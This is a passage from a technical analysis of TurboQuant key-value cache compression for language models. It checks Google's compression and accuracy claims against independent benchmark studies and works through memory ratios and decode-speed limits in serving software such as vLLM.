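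Because the outputs were shortened, errors later in an answer had no effect on the score. This doesn't obviously favour TurboQuant, provided Google shortened the uncompressed model's outputs in the same way. Neither benchmark shows how TurboQuant performs when a model writes thousands of tokens, each of which depends on a compressed cache. TurboQuant lost more accuracy in several independent tests, some of which required long answers.

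### What changed in the conference version

Zandieh and colleagues presented the paper at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. In the conference abstract, they repeat the preprint's claims of "absolute quality neutrality" at 3.5 bits and "marginal quality degradation" at 2.5 bits.

One set of LongBench scores changed from the preprint, however. Paper Notes lists an average of 49.74 for 2.5-bit TurboQuant on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which cuts the gap to the uncompressed model from 0.62 to 0.32. The scores for 3-bit KIVI, PolarQuant, 3.5-bit TurboQuant and the uncompressed model are unchanged.

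| TurboQuant at 2.5 bits | Preprint | Conference version | Uncompressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One document | 44.16 | 44.88 | 45.29 |
| Several documents | 44.96 | 44.01 | 45.16 |
| Summaries | 24.80 | 26.75 | 26.55 |
| Few-shot | 68.01 | 68.39 | 68.38 |
| Synthetic | 59.65 | 59.07 | 59.54 |
| Code | 45.76 | 46.03 | 46.28 |
| Average | 49.44 | 49.74 | 50.06 |

The 2.5-bit configuration's weak spot was summaries in the preprint and is questions about several documents in the conference version. A new random rotation alone seems unlikely to explain the change, since the summary score rose by 1.95 points and its standard deviation across Ann and colleagues' five runs was only 0.11. Google's researchers probably also changed the configuration, perhaps the split between outlier and ordinary channels. Either way, the loss is small, and the configuration that reduces memory more than sixfold is still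 the one that has it.

### What the blog post adds

In the March 2026 blog post, Zandieh and Mirrokni say they ran LongBench, Needle-in-a-Haystack, ZeroSCROLLS, RULER and L-Eval on open models from the Gemma and Mistral families. However, the post's LongBench chart shows Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

Published scores exist only for LongBench and the needle test. Zandieh and Mirrokni give none for ZeroSCROLLS, RULER or L-Eval, and those benchmarks don't appear in the preprint's experiments. The preprint also has no Gemma results, and its only results for a Mistral model are the Ministral scores.

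The missing RULER scores would be the most useful. RULER has thirteen tasks, and some of them require the model to pick the right item out of many similar ones or to combine information from the entire text. A model that can find one odd sentence may still fail at these. In *AnchorKV*'s tests, the compression methods' scores differed far more on such tasks than on the easy ones.

The post also claims that TurboQuant gives perfect results on needle tasks while reducing the cache "by a factor of at least 6x", and that it can compress the cache to 3 bits without any loss of accuracy. The paper has no LongBench result at 3 bits, and its needle test ran at a quarter of the full cache size.

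### From bits to a ratio

The compression ratio follows directly from the bit-width, because an uncompressed number takes 16 bits:

compression ratio = 16 / (bits per number)

For Llama-3.3-70B with a full context window, whose cache takes 40 GiB in BF16, this gives:

| Bits per number | Ratio | Cache at 131,072 tokens | Google's LongBench result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.0 | 10 GiB | none |
| 3.5 | 4.6 | 8.75 GiB | same average as uncompressed |
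| 3 | 5.3 | 7.5 GiB | none |
| 2.5 | 6.4 | 6.25 GiB | 0.62 points lower, later 0.32 |

The LongBench results in the last column are for the 8B model. A sixfold reduction requires 2.67 bits or fewer, and 2.5 is the only bit-width in the table that low.

The claims in the blog post can't all describe the same setting. Storing 16-bit numbers in three bits each makes them 5.3 times smaller, not six. A variable-length code would save at most another 5 percent, according to Zandieh and colleagues, which would raise 5.3 to about 5.6. The post also reports a speedup of up to eightfold on one step, which Zandieh and Mirrokni measured against 32-bit keys. Against that baseline, 3-bit codes would be almost 11 times smaller, so it is unlikely to be the baseline for "at least 6x".

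The sixfold figure most likely comes from the 2.5-bit version, whose ratio of 6.4 rounds down to six. Zandieh and Mirrokni may have rerun the needle test at 2.5 bits without publishing the details, and perfect recall would not be surprising on such an easy test. Or they may have combined the ratio of one version with the retrieval score of another.

The preprint already mixes figures from different compression levels in this way. Its introduction reports perfect retrieval and strong results on other tasks with compression "exceeding 5×", but the needle-in-a-haystack section describes a retrieval test at 4×. The LongBench section gives a factor of at least 4.5, which matches the 3.5-bit version. Only the 2.5-bit version exceeds 5×.

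Google's own measurements, taken at face value, show a compression ratio of 4.6 with no loss on LongBench, and 6.4 with a loss of about 1 percent or less. Both results come from small models with 7 or 8 billion weights.

### The cost of the extra numbers

These ratios leave out the stored length of each vector, which adds 0.125 bits per number. Including it lowers the ratio from 4.0 to 3.9 at 4 bits, from 5.3 to 5.1 at 3 bits, and from 6.4 to 6.1 at 2.5 bits.

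The overhead takes up a larger share of memory as the codes get smaller, so researchers who work at very low bit-widths look for ways to reduce it. *Tailoring the Quantization Space for 1-Bit KV Cache Compression* (2026) compares a method that stores a 16-bit scale with every key to one that shares a single scale among eight heads. Sharing cuts the overhead from 0.125 to 0.016 bits per number. The rotation matrix and the codebook use almost no memory by comparison, since their size doesn't grow with the text.

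Whether Google's 2.5 bits already include the lengths is unclear. The preprint's formula really comes to 2.25, and the lengths of the two groups of channels may account for the missing quarter of a bit. Ann and colleagues include the lengths in this way in their own 3.5-bit setup for keys:

(32 × 4 + 96 × 3 + 2 × 16) / 128 = 3.5

If Google did the same, the 6.4 is a true ratio with nothing left to add.

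QJL also needs the length of the residual, so a vector split into two groups would carry four lengths instead of two. Codes averaging 2.25 bits would then take 2.75 bits in all, and the compression ratio would be 5.8. Zandieh and colleagues don't specify whether they used QJL in the LongBench test, so the reduction could be more or less than sixfold. *Read What Matters* points out that any comparison with TurboQuant has to identify the variant and count its auxiliary data.

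Bit-widths in other papers need the same careful reading. Ann and colleagues use 3.5 bits only for the keys and store the values at 2 bits. Their cache therefore averages 2.75 bits per number, not counting the lengths of the values, which gives a compression ratio of 5.8.

### Compression in serving software

The version of TurboQuant available in vLLM stores somewhat more data than the bare algorithm. According to vLLM's documentation, a key of 128 numbers with 4-bit codes takes 64 bytes, plus 2 for its vector length. A value takes 64 bytes, plus 4 for the scale and offset that evenly spaced levels require. The total is 134 bytes per token and KV head, compared with 512 in BF16, which is a 3.8-fold reduction. Each number takes about 4.2 bits on average.

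Shorter vectors compress a little less, because each needs the same number of extra bytes but holds fewer numbers. With a head dimension of 64, the compression ratio at 4 bits would be about 3.7.

A larger part of the saving is lost because vLLM leaves the first two and last two layers uncompressed in models that use full attention throughout. The reason given in the documentation is a test on the small model Qwen3-4B. When those layers were compressed too, the settings with 3-bit keys lost about 30 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

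For Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers, the calculation for one token and one KV head is:

- 76 compressed layers × 134 bytes = 10,184 bytes
- 4 uncompressed layers × 512 bytes = 2,048 bytes
- total = 12,232 bytes, instead of 80 × 512 = 40,960

With four layers exempt from compression, the whole cache shrinks by a factor of 3.35. Those layers are 5 percent of the model but take up 17 percent of the compressed cache. At a full context window, the cache goes from 40 GiB to about 12 GiB. A sixfold reduction would have left less than 7 GiB.

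Shallower models lose more compression, because the four uncompressed layers are a larger share of the total. Llama-3.1-8B has only 32 layers, so its compression ratio at 4 bits falls to 2.8. AMD's *4-bit KV Caching in LMCache* describes a deployment in between, where a 62-layer model keeps 4 layers in BF16 and stores the other 58 at 134 bytes per token and head, for a ratio of 3.2.

The same calculation gives the ratio for each of vLLM's settings. The table applies it to Llama-3.3-70B and to Qwen3-30B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba with 48 layers:

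| Setting | Bytes per token and head | Compressed layers only | Qwen3-30B, 48 layers | Llama-3.3-70B, 80 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 512 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FP8, all layers | 256 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 8-bit keys, 4-bit values | 196 | 2.6 | 2.30 | 2.42 |
| 4-bit keys and values | 134 | 3.8 | 3.09 | 3.35 |
| 3-bit keys, 4-bit values | 118 | 4.3 | 3.39 | 3.72 |
| 3-bit keys and values | 102 | 5.0 | 3.76 | 4.18 |

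vLLM's documentation lists about 3.5 for 3-bit keys with 4-bit values, but its own byte counts give 4.3. For the other settings the two agree closely.

Kurtić and colleagues measured almost exactly the range in the table. On two H100s, the TurboQuant settings let Qwen3-30B hold between 2.3 and 3.7 times as many tokens as an uncompressed cache. They put the 4-bit version at up to 3.4 times and the version with 8-bit keys at 2.4, which match the Llama column. The shortfall from six comes from using 4 bits instead of 2.5, from the extra numbers stored with each vector, and from the exempt layers.

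The exempt layers also make sixfold compression impractical for this design. To shrink an 80-layer model's whole cache sixfold with four layers in BF16, the other 76 would have to average less than 2 bits per number, overheads included. In a 32-layer model, the remaining 28 would have to average about three quarters of a bit.

LMDeploy, another serving program, stores keys at 4 bits, including QJL, and values at 2 bits, according to LMDeploy's *INT4/INT8 KV Cache*. That averages 3 bits before overheads, a 5.3-fold reduction in memory. For Apple computers, vLLM's *TurboQuant KV Cache Compression* gives a reduction of 2.5 to 5 times, depending on the settings.

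TurboQuant+, a port of the method to llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on personal computers, does have a format with a ratio above six. A summary of TurboQuant+ lists formats that reduce memory by 3.8 to 6.4 times. The smallest takes 2.5 bits per number, which would be consistent with 2-bit codes plus a 16-bit length for every 32 numbers. Larger blocks increase the ratio because they need fewer stored lengths. The 3-bit format takes 3.5 bits per number and reaches 4.6 times with a length for every 32 numbers, and takes 3.125 bits and reaches 5.1 times with one for every 128.

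### Against an FP8 cache

All of these ratios use BF16 as the baseline. FP8 takes half the memory of BF16, so every ratio halves for an operator who already stores the cache in FP8. Google's sixfold reduction becomes threefold, and the reduction from the 3.5-bit version, which matched the uncompressed model on LongBench, becomes 2.3-fold.

In vLLM, switching Llama-3.3-70B from FP8 to 4-bit TurboQuant shrinks the cache by a factor of 1.67, from 20 GiB to about 12 GiB at a full context window. Using 8-bit keys and 4-bit values shrinks it by a factor of only 1.2 compared with FP8, because the keys stay at 8 bits and the exempt layers go from 8 bits to 16.

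## Does the model's output stay as good?

With 4 bits per number, TurboQuant usually lowers a model's accuracy by a few points at most. With 3 bits, the losses are much larger on very long documents and on problems that need long answers, reaching about 20 points on hard mathematics and programming. The broadest evidence comes from tests that Kurtić and colleagues at the software company Red Hat published on vLLM's website in May 2026. They ran these tests because most earlier results came from small models on short texts, which put little strain on a compressed cache.

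### How the vLLM study worked

Kurtić and colleagues tested retrieval from long texts on Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-30B-Instruct. They tested reasoning on Qwen3-30B-Thinking, which works through a problem at length before it answers, and MiniMax-M2.7, which has more than 200 billion weights.

The tests compared vLLM's four TurboQuant settings with two baselines, an uncompressed BF16 cache and an FP8 cache. The settings range from 8-bit keys with 4-bit values down to 3 bits for both.

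The retrieval benchmark was OpenAI's MRCR. The model receives a long conversation in which a user makes nearly the same request several times, and it must reproduce the reply to one of them, such as the second of several poems on the same subject. The cache must therefore preserve the order of very similar passages and the differences between them. Kurtić and colleagues ran the benchmark five times at each length and combined the scores for all lengths into one percentage, the area under the curve.

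The other four benchmarks have short prompts and long answers, so most of the cache consists of the model's own working:

- AIME25 has 30 competition mathematics problems whose answers are whole numbers.
- MATH500 has 500 mathematics problems, most of them easier.
- GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice science questions at graduate level.
- LiveCodeBench has programming problems, and a solution counts only if the code passes its tests.

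Models choose their words partly at random, and one problem on AIME25 is worth 3.3 points, so a single run is weak evidence. Kurtić and colleagues averaged ten runs on AIME25 and LiveCodeBench and five on the other two benchmarks.

### Retrieval from long texts

Qwen3-30B-Instruct accepts up to 256,000 tokens, and its scores show a clear break between 4-bit and 3-bit keys:

| Cache | MRCR score (%) | Share of the BF16 score |
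|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 45.8 | 100% |
| FP8 | 43.1 | 94% |
| 8-bit keys, 4-bit values | 43.0 | 94% |
| 4-bit keys and values | 42.3 | 92% |
| 3-bit keys, 4-bit values | 33.5 | 73% |
| 3-bit keys and values | 31.2 | 68% |

The top three scores lie within one standard deviation of each other. The 4-bit setting scores 3.5 points below BF16 but less than a point below FP8, so an operator who already uses FP8 would hardly notice the change on this test. Most of the loss at 3 bits came at lengths between 128,000 and 256,000 tokens.

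On Llama-3.3-70B, the two settings with more bits scored about 52 percent. With 3-bit keys, the score was 48.6 percent with 4-bit values and 50.3 percent with 3-bit values. Extra bits should not lower the score, so that gap is probably noise. The loss from 3-bit keys again grew with context length, to as much as 8 points at 64,000 tokens. Kurtić and colleagues did not test longer contexts because the model scores below 10 percent at its full window even without compression.

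A longer text makes the model's task harder because each query has to pick the right key out of more candidates, and every candidate's score contains some rounding error. *AnchorKV* gives a bound on the resulting error that holds for any method of approximating keys and values:

‖y − ŷ‖ ≤ Σ wₜ ‖vₜ − v̂ₜ‖ + 2 · V · tanh(‖q‖ · Δ / √d)

Here y is the correct output of one attention head and ŷ is the output from the compressed cache. The sum runs over all tokens, wₜ is the attention weight on token t, and vₜ and v̂ₜ are its original and decoded values. V is the length of the longest value vector, and Δ is the largest error in any key.

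The error bound averages the value errors, weighted by attention, so an error on a token that the query ignores hardly matters. Its term for the keys depends on the worst key error in the text, which is likely to be larger in a longer text. Real errors are usually well below this bound, but it helps explain why storing the keys with one fewer bit does so much damage.

### Long answers

On Qwen3-30B-Thinking, FP8 and the setting with 8-bit keys kept more than 98 percent of the baseline's average accuracy. The 4-bit setting kept 96 percent, so a model that used to solve 80 problems in 100 would solve about 77. Both settings with 3-bit keys lost about 20 points on the hardest benchmarks, AIME25 and LiveCodeBench, and about 4 points even on MATH500.

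MiniMax-M2.7 lost less accuracy. It kept more than 99 percent of its accuracy with FP8 and with 8-bit keys, lost a modest amount at 4 bits, and lost up to 8 points with 3-bit keys. Kurtić and colleagues report a loss of between 1 and 4 points at 4 bits on most of their benchmarks.

In *KVarN*, Muller, Bich and colleagues (2026) tested vLLM's 3-bit setting on two smaller models, with three runs per benchmark. They work at Huawei and were developing a competing method, but their TurboQuant results agree with Red Hat's. In the table, HumanEval is a test of writing short Python functions, and AIME24 is the previous year's version of AIME25.

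| Model | Benchmark | Tokens per answer, uncompressed | Score, uncompressed | Score, 3-bit TurboQuant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | HumanEval | 2,764 | 88.8 | 86.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | MATH500 | 3,857 | 82.6 | 77.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | AIME24 | 12,477 | 61.1 | 48.9 |
| Phi-4-14B | HumanEval | 3,015 | 88.9 | 88.0 |
| Phi-4-14B | MATH500 | 2,839 | 84.9 | 74.2 |
| Phi-4-14B | AIME24 | 11,747 | 62.2 | 52.2 |

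Compression also made the answers longer. On AIME24, Qwen3-4B generated 13,642 tokens per answer instead of 12,477, or 9 percent more, and Phi-4-14B generated 11 percent more. The extra tokens take time to generate and occupy cache memory, which offsets part of the savings from compression.

These scores would be far worse if vLLM compressed every layer. Muller and colleagues count 4.6 bits per number for the "3-bit" cache of Qwen3-4B, because four of its 36 layers stay in BF16. Yun, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Output-Aware Rotation for INT2 KV-Cache Quantization*, ran vLLM's TurboQuant at 3.25 bits, which leaves no room for uncompressed layers. Their averages over five reasoning and coding benchmarks were:

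| Model | Uncompressed | TurboQuant, 3.25 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 67.6 | 18.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.7 | 43.9 |
| Phi-4-14B | 58.6 | 53.6 |

On AIME25, the smallest model's score fell from 71.3 to 16.7, a drop too large to be due to chance. The 5-point loss on Phi-4-14B is uncertain because Yun and colleagues ran TurboQuant only once, as vLLM's implementation was slow on long answers.

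### Why errors build up

Muller and colleagues argue that the usual tests miss this damage because they compress a fixed text all at once. The model computes correct keys and values for a document, the software rounds them, and the model gives a short answer. During a long answer, rounding errors feed into one another:

1. A new token's query reads the compressed cache, so the output of the attention step is slightly wrong.
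2. The next layer computes its key and value from that output, so they are slightly wrong before any rounding.
3. The software rounds them, which adds another error, and stores them.
4. Every later token reads these keys and values and passes the errors on.

An error may change which token the model picks. A wrong digit or a dropped minus sign then becomes part of the text, and the rest of the reasoning builds on it.

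To measure the build-up, Muller and colleagues fed a text to Qwen3-4B in blocks and compressed the cache after each one, so that the model processed later blocks using the compressed cache. KIVI did worse than their own method, and the gap grew with the length of the text. The experiment didn't include TurboQuant. They also trace the worst errors to keys whose decoded length is wrong, which should be less of a problem for TurboQuant because it stores each vector's length separately. The four steps above apply to any lossy cache, but the weakness involving key lengths may not.

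In another of their experiments, restoring the worst 5 percent of the errors to full precision improved the model's output more than restoring the other 95 percent, although the 95 percent contained more of the total squared error. TurboQuant chooses its codebook to minimise the average squared error, so it may achieve a low average and still leave the few errors that matter most.

Qwen3-4B's score on AIME24 fell from 61.1 to 48.9, which means it solved a fifth fewer problems. By a rough calculation, one fatal error per 56,000 tokens would be enough to cause this drop, if every token carried the same risk of ruining the answer. At that rate, a 100-token answer would fail only 0.2 percent of the time, too rarely for a benchmark with short answers to detect.

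At the same rate, Qwen3-4B should lose 6.7 percent of its correct answers on MATH500 and 4.8 percent on HumanEval. It actually lost 6.8 and 2.9 percent. The calculation fails for Phi-4-14B, which lost slightly more on MATH500 than on AIME24, even though its MATH500 answers were only a quarter as long. Length matters, but some models and tasks are sensitive for other reasons.

### Differences between models

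Chakrabarti and colleagues at AMD tested three models on GPQA Diamond and on LongCodeBench, which uses codebases of 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. They used FP8 as the baseline and grouped the results by prompt or answer length to see whether scores fell more for longer ones.

MiniMax M2.5 uses full attention in every layer, so compression affects nearly the whole model. With 4-bit keys and values, its accuracy matched FP8, but with 3-bit keys and 4-bit values it lost accuracy on both long prompts and long answers.

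Qwen3.5-35B lost little output quality with either 3-bit keys or a combination of 4-bit keys and 2-bit values. Only 10 of its 40 attention layers have a KV cache that grows with the text. The other 30 use linear attention, which TurboQuant doesn't compress, so most of the model works with exact numbers.

GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, was the most sensitive of the three models to compression. Its accuracy fell sharply with 3-bit keys on long prompts and long answers. Chakrabarti and colleagues attribute this sensitivity to the model's narrow attention heads, which have 64 numbers per key, compared with 128 or 256 in the other two models. They left out its results for 2-bit values because the measurements were inconsistent.

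The mathematics of rounding supports this explanation. For a query and key of given lengths, the squared error of a score is the codebook's squared error divided by the head dimension. Halving the dimension makes the typical error about 1.4 times as large, because errors can cancel over fewer products. Going from 4 bits to 3 makes it about 1.9 times as large. A 3-bit key with 64 numbers thus has about 2.7 times the typical score error of a 4-bit key with 128.

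That explanation rests on one model, and GPT-OSS-120B differs from the others in more than its head size. Its result also complicates AMD's advice that models with mixed attention types can tolerate fewer bits. Half of the model's layers use full attention and half use a sliding window, which covers only recent tokens, yet 3-bit keys degraded its output most. Chakrabarti and colleagues therefore recommend 4-bit keys for any model with narrow heads, and 4 bits for both keys and values in models with full attention throughout.

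Larger models seem to lose less quality. In Yun and colleagues' tests, losses shrank from 49 points at 4 billion weights to 22 at 8 billion and 5 at 14 billion, although the largest of these models comes from a different family. Kurtić and colleagues also found smaller losses on MiniMax-M2.7 than on Qwen3-30B-Thinking. But even a model with more than 200 billion weights lost up to 8 points with 3-bit keys.

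### Rebuilding TurboQuant without official code

Two research groups that used TurboQuant as a baseline for their own methods report that Google had released no code for it. Both used versions written by volunteers and had to decide details that the paper does not specify.

*AnchorKV* aimed for the 3.5-bit version, which Google reports is as good as an uncompressed cache. It first tried the channel split described in the TurboQuant paper, which gives more bits to a fixed set of outlier channels, and lost about 7 points on LongBench. It then followed the volunteers' approach, keeping the four largest numbers in each key in 16 bits and storing the rest in 3 bits. This comes to about 3.4 bits per number, not counting the bits that store the vector's length. *AnchorKV* also left the latest 128 tokens uncompressed and applied compression in every layer.

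This version reproduced Google's LongBench result but did worse on the harder tasks in RULER:

| Test | Llama-3.1-8B, uncompressed | Llama-3.1-8B, TurboQuant | Llama-3.1-70B, uncompressed | Llama-3.1-70B, TurboQuant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongBench | 50.0 | 49.7 | 53.4 | 53.4 |
| RULER, 32,000 tokens | 88.3 | 85.7 | 95.0 | 93.8 |
| RULER, 64,000 tokens | 86.4 | 81.8 | 88.2 | 86.9 |
| RULER, 96,000 tokens | 84.1 | 76.1 | not tested | not tested |

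Results varied widely between tasks, which the average doesn't show. When the 8B model had to find a single hidden item, it scored at least 98 percent at every length, which agrees with Google's needle test. On the hardest version of a task that required finding one item among many similar ones, its score fell from 99 to 89 percent at 32,000 tokens, from 97 to 64 at 64,000, and from 95 to 32 at 96,000. The 70B model lost only 2 points on this task at 32,000 tokens and 4 at 64,000.

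Mistral-Small, with 24 billion weights, lost 5.7 points on RULER at 64,000 tokens. About two thirds of that loss came from one task, finding the most common words in a text, where its score fell from 49.7 to zero. That drop looks more like a failure in this implementation than a gradual loss of precision.

In *OScaR*, Su, Yang and colleagues (2026) used TurboQuant+ with codes averaging 2.5 bits, the bit-width behind Google's sixfold figure. They gave outlier channels more bits, left out QJL, and compressed the keys and values of every layer. Their version also stores two 32-bit lengths per vector, which raises the total to 3 bits per number and lowers the compression to 5.3 times.

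On eight LongBench-E tasks, Llama-3.1-8B's average score fell from 41.7 to 40.0 and Qwen3-8B's from 49.6 to 47.6. Google reported losses of 0.62 points or less at 2.5 bits, though on a different selection of tasks. Qwen3-8B's largest loss was in finding the passage that matches a given summary, where its score fell from 95.8 to 88.9.

Below 2.5 bits, scores on harder tasks fall sharply. *D-Quant* (2026) reports RULER scores for TurboQuant at 2.19 bits, or about 7.3 times compression. Llama-3.1-8B dropped from 89.7 to 77.8 and Qwen3-8B from 87.3 to 54.5. The differences between compression methods were much smaller on LongBench-E.

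### Why Google saw almost no loss

*AnchorKV* ran the same code on the same model and measured a loss of 0.3 points on LongBench and 8 points on RULER at 96,000 tokens, so differences in code or model can't explain the gap. RULER's answers are short, so errors that build up over a long answer can't explain it either. The tests differ in difficulty. LongBench has few tasks in which a small change in attention scores leads to a wrong answer, and Google's needle test has none.

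TurboQuant also has a weakness on long answers. Google's published tests could not detect it because they covered only short outputs, so the LongBench scores don't rule out large losses on AIME25.

Small models tend to lose more from compression, so a test on Llama-3.1-8B should, if anything, make TurboQuant look worse than it would on a larger model. Google's choice of small models therefore does not explain its good results. But testing only small models provides little evidence of how the method behaves on the models that companies serve.

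The studies also tested different bit-widths, so none of Google's published scores contradict Red Hat's finding that models fail at hard reasoning with 3-bit keys. That finding does contradict the blog post's claim that compressing to 3 bits doesn't reduce accuracy.

### Do the variants explain the losses?

None of these groups tested the published TurboQuant algorithm, but most of the known changes to it should have raised accuracy.

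Leaving out QJL is one example. When Su and colleagues put it back into TurboQuant+, the score of Qwen3-VL-8B on a test of reading text in images fell from 847 to 626 out of 1,000. vLLM also departs from the paper by leaving some layers uncompressed, and Yun and colleagues' results suggest that 3-bit TurboQuant would do much worse if those layers were compressed too. The *AnchorKV* version kept each key's largest numbers and the most recent tokens in 16 bits, which also helps preserve quality.

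The reply is stronger on outlier channels, because vLLM gives every channel of a key the same number of bits, while Google's fractional versions give outliers more. Extra bits for the right channels could reduce the largest errors, which Muller and colleagues found to matter most. *AnchorKV* also reports a failure with the published split, which suggests that the TurboQuant paper omits some detail or that the *AnchorKV* team misread it. Google's own version may therefore be better than any of the rebuilds.

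Even if that is right, the claim of no loss doesn't hold for retrieval. The rebuild that gave outliers special treatment matched Google's result on LongBench but still lost 8 points on RULER. Agrawal and Mayer also found TurboQuant less robust than other methods that store every token in fewer bits.

TurboQuant's effect on reasoning at 3.5 bits is still unknown. Red Hat, Huawei, and Yun and colleagues all used vLLM's code with uniform 3-bit keys, and nobody has published AIME or LiveCodeBench scores for a 3.5-bit version with outlier channels. Its scores could fall anywhere between vLLM's 3-bit and 4-bit results. Until someone tests it, 4-bit keys are the lowest setting with good evidence for long answers.

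## Does a smaller cache make inference faster?

A smaller cache can speed up decoding because the chip reads fewer bytes for each token, but so far TurboQuant has mostly slowed it down. In vLLM on Nvidia chips, all four TurboQuant settings produced fewer tokens per second than an uncompressed cache. AMD has rewritten the code for its own chips and nearly closed the gap, though FP8 is still faster. Google's eightfold speed-up applies to one part of attention and is measured against a 32-bit format that serving software doesn't normally use for the cache.

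### The eightfold figure

Zandieh and Mirrokni report that an H100 computes attention logits up to eight times as fast with 4-bit TurboQuant as with unquantized 32-bit keys. They timed only the logits, which are the scores a query gets against the keys before the softmax. Their baseline was a program in JAX, Google's library for numerical computing.

The eightfold speed-up matches the reduction in key size from 32 bits to 4. If the chip spends nearly all its time fetching keys, a version that fetches an eighth of the bytes should finish in an eighth of the time. The result therefore looks like the best case, in which decoding the codes adds almost no time. Deployed caches use 16 or 8 bits per number, so the same reasoning gives at most a fourfold speed-up over BF16 and a twofold one over FP8.

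Computing the scores is only part of a decode step, because the chip also has to read the values and the model's weights. Zandieh and Mirrokni write that whole models ran faster with TurboQuant too, but they give a speed-up figure only for the scores.

### What a decode step could gain

Dividing the bytes that a decode step reads by the memory bandwidth gives the shortest time the step can take:

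step time = (weight bytes + cache bytes) / memory bandwidth

Four H100s together read about 13.4 terabytes per second from memory. If they run Llama-3.3-70B in BF16 with 32 requests of 8,192 tokens each, reading the roughly 140 GB of weights takes 10.5 milliseconds. Reading the cache, which is 32 × 8,192 × 327,680 bytes, or 86 GB, takes another 6.4 milliseconds. One step therefore takes at least 16.9 milliseconds.

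Compression shortens only the 6.4 milliseconds:

| Cache | Time to read the cache | Step time | Speed-up over BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 6.4 ms | 16.9 ms | 1 |
| FP8 | 3.2 ms | 13.7 ms | 1.23 |
| 4-bit TurboQuant in vLLM, 3.35 times smaller | 1.9 ms | 12.4 ms | 1.36 |
| 2.5-bit TurboQuant, 6.4 times smaller | 1.0 ms | 11.5 ms | 1.47 |
| No cache to read at all | 0 ms | 10.5 ms | 1.61 |

A cache 6.4 times smaller makes this step at most about 1.5 times as fast, not counting any time spent on dequantization. Google's eightfold speed-up of the scores would make the whole step only 1.2 times as fast, because it would cut only the time spent on the keys, from 3.2 milliseconds to 0.4.

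The gain depends on the workload. With a single user at 8,192 tokens, the cache takes only 0.2 milliseconds to read, so compression can save no more than 2 percent of the step. If the operator also stores the weights in 8 bits, reading them takes only 5.2 milliseconds, and the best-case speedup for 32 users rises from 1.5 times to almost 1.9 times. An operator who already has an FP8 cache can gain much less. In the table, going from FP8 to 4-bit TurboQuant saves 1.3 of 13.7 milliseconds, or about 10 percent.

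The formula leaves out arithmetic, communication between the chips and the time to decode the codes. It also doesn't apply to prefill.

### Speed in vLLM

Alongside their accuracy tests, Kurtić and colleagues measured the speed of vLLM's four TurboQuant settings with Qwen3-30B on two H100s and Llama-3.3-70B on four.

The latency test used batches of 1 to 64 requests, with prompts of 1,024 tokens and answers of 256 tokens. TurboQuant took about 10 to 60 percent longer than BF16 on Qwen3-30B and 10 to 68 percent longer on Llama-3.3-70B. FP8 took about the same time as BF16.

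These prompts are short, so compressing the cache could save little time. With 64 requests, the Llama model's cache averages about 24 GB, compared with 140 GB of weights, and removing it would make a decode step at most 1.17 times as fast. But short prompts don't explain why TurboQuant was slower than BF16. Reading the uncompressed cache should take less than 2 milliseconds per step, so a slowdown of up to 68 percent suggests that dequantization took several times as long as the reading it saved. On Llama-3.3-70B, the overhead also tended to grow with batch size, although operators most need a smaller cache when batches are large.

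Kurtić and colleagues measured throughput on 200 requests with prompts of 256, 1,024 and 4,096 tokens and averaged the results. On Qwen3-30B, TurboQuant's throughput ranged from 80 percent of BF16's with 8-bit keys to 73 percent with 3 bits throughout. On Llama-3.3-70B, the range was 75 to 66 percent. FP8 again matched BF16. Because no prompt exceeded 4,096 tokens, these tests don't show how TurboQuant performs on very long texts, where a compressed cache is most attractive.

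TurboQuant beat BF16 in one measurement, when a burst of 300 requests to Llama-3.3-70B exhausted the memory. For the slowest one percent of requests, the first token took about 17 seconds with BF16, under 3.5 seconds with TurboQuant and about 1.3 seconds with FP8.

FP8 came out ahead here despite compressing less, probably because halving the cache was enough to end the queue, so TurboQuant's extra compression could not reduce waiting any further. Each request had 1,024 tokens of prompt and 512 of answer, so all 300 caches at full length would take about 151 GB in BF16. Four H100s have at most 180 GB left after loading the weights, and the software needs some of that. In FP8 the caches need only 75 GB.

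TurboQuant also generated tokens more slowly once an answer had begun. In the burst, it took 1.5 to 2.5 times as long per token as BF16, while FP8 was almost twice as fast as BF16. Qwen3-30B had spare memory, so there was no queue for TurboQuant to remove, and the wait for a first token was up to twice as long as with BF16.

### Why FP8 avoids the penalty

An H100's tensor cores, which multiply blocks of numbers at once, accept FP8 numbers as they are stored, and vLLM converts the query to FP8 to match. With TurboQuant, the chip must first extract each 4-bit code from its byte, look it up in the codebook and write the result as a BF16 number.

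That work is small for one number, but the chip has very little time for it. Zhang (2026), in *Fast 4-bit KV-Cache Decoding on Hopper GPUs*, calculates that an H100 can carry out about 10 instructions for each byte that arrives at full bandwidth. Its successor, the H200, can carry out only about 7 because its memory is faster. A BF16 number takes two bytes, so the H100 can spend about 20 instructions on it without falling behind. A 4-bit number takes half a byte, which leaves about five instructions, even though compression adds to the work.

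Zhang counted the instructions in two 4-bit kernels, GPU programs that vLLM uses on the H200 to compute attention during decode. One kernel needed 8.3 instructions per number and the other 22.5, but the chip had time for only about four. They used 19 and 8 percent of the available bandwidth. Both kernels decode 4-bit formats other than TurboQuant's, but TurboQuant's codebook lookup for every key coordinate creates the same problem.

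*Read What Matters* reports a direct measurement of TurboQuant for one attention layer on an A10G, a smaller and older Nvidia chip. With one request of about 8,000 tokens, attention took 0.154 milliseconds with 4-bit TurboQuant and 0.051 milliseconds with an uncompressed cache, so TurboQuant was three times slower even though it read only about a quarter of the bytes.

With FP8, the speedup comes much closer to matching the reduction in cache size. In Kübler and colleagues' test of Llama-3.1-8B with a single user, each token in the prompt added 24 nanoseconds to a decode step with FP8, compared with 44 for BF16. FP8 therefore took 54 percent of the time per token for 50 percent of the bytes. It also added a fixed 0.14 milliseconds to each step, so it was faster than BF16 only beyond about 7,000 tokens.

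With eight users and prompts of about 20,000 tokens, FP8 raised throughput by 14.9 percent and cut the median gap between tokens from 15.2 to 12.9 milliseconds. That saving of 2.3 milliseconds is roughly two thirds of the approximately 3.3 milliseconds the step-time formula predicts for this workload.

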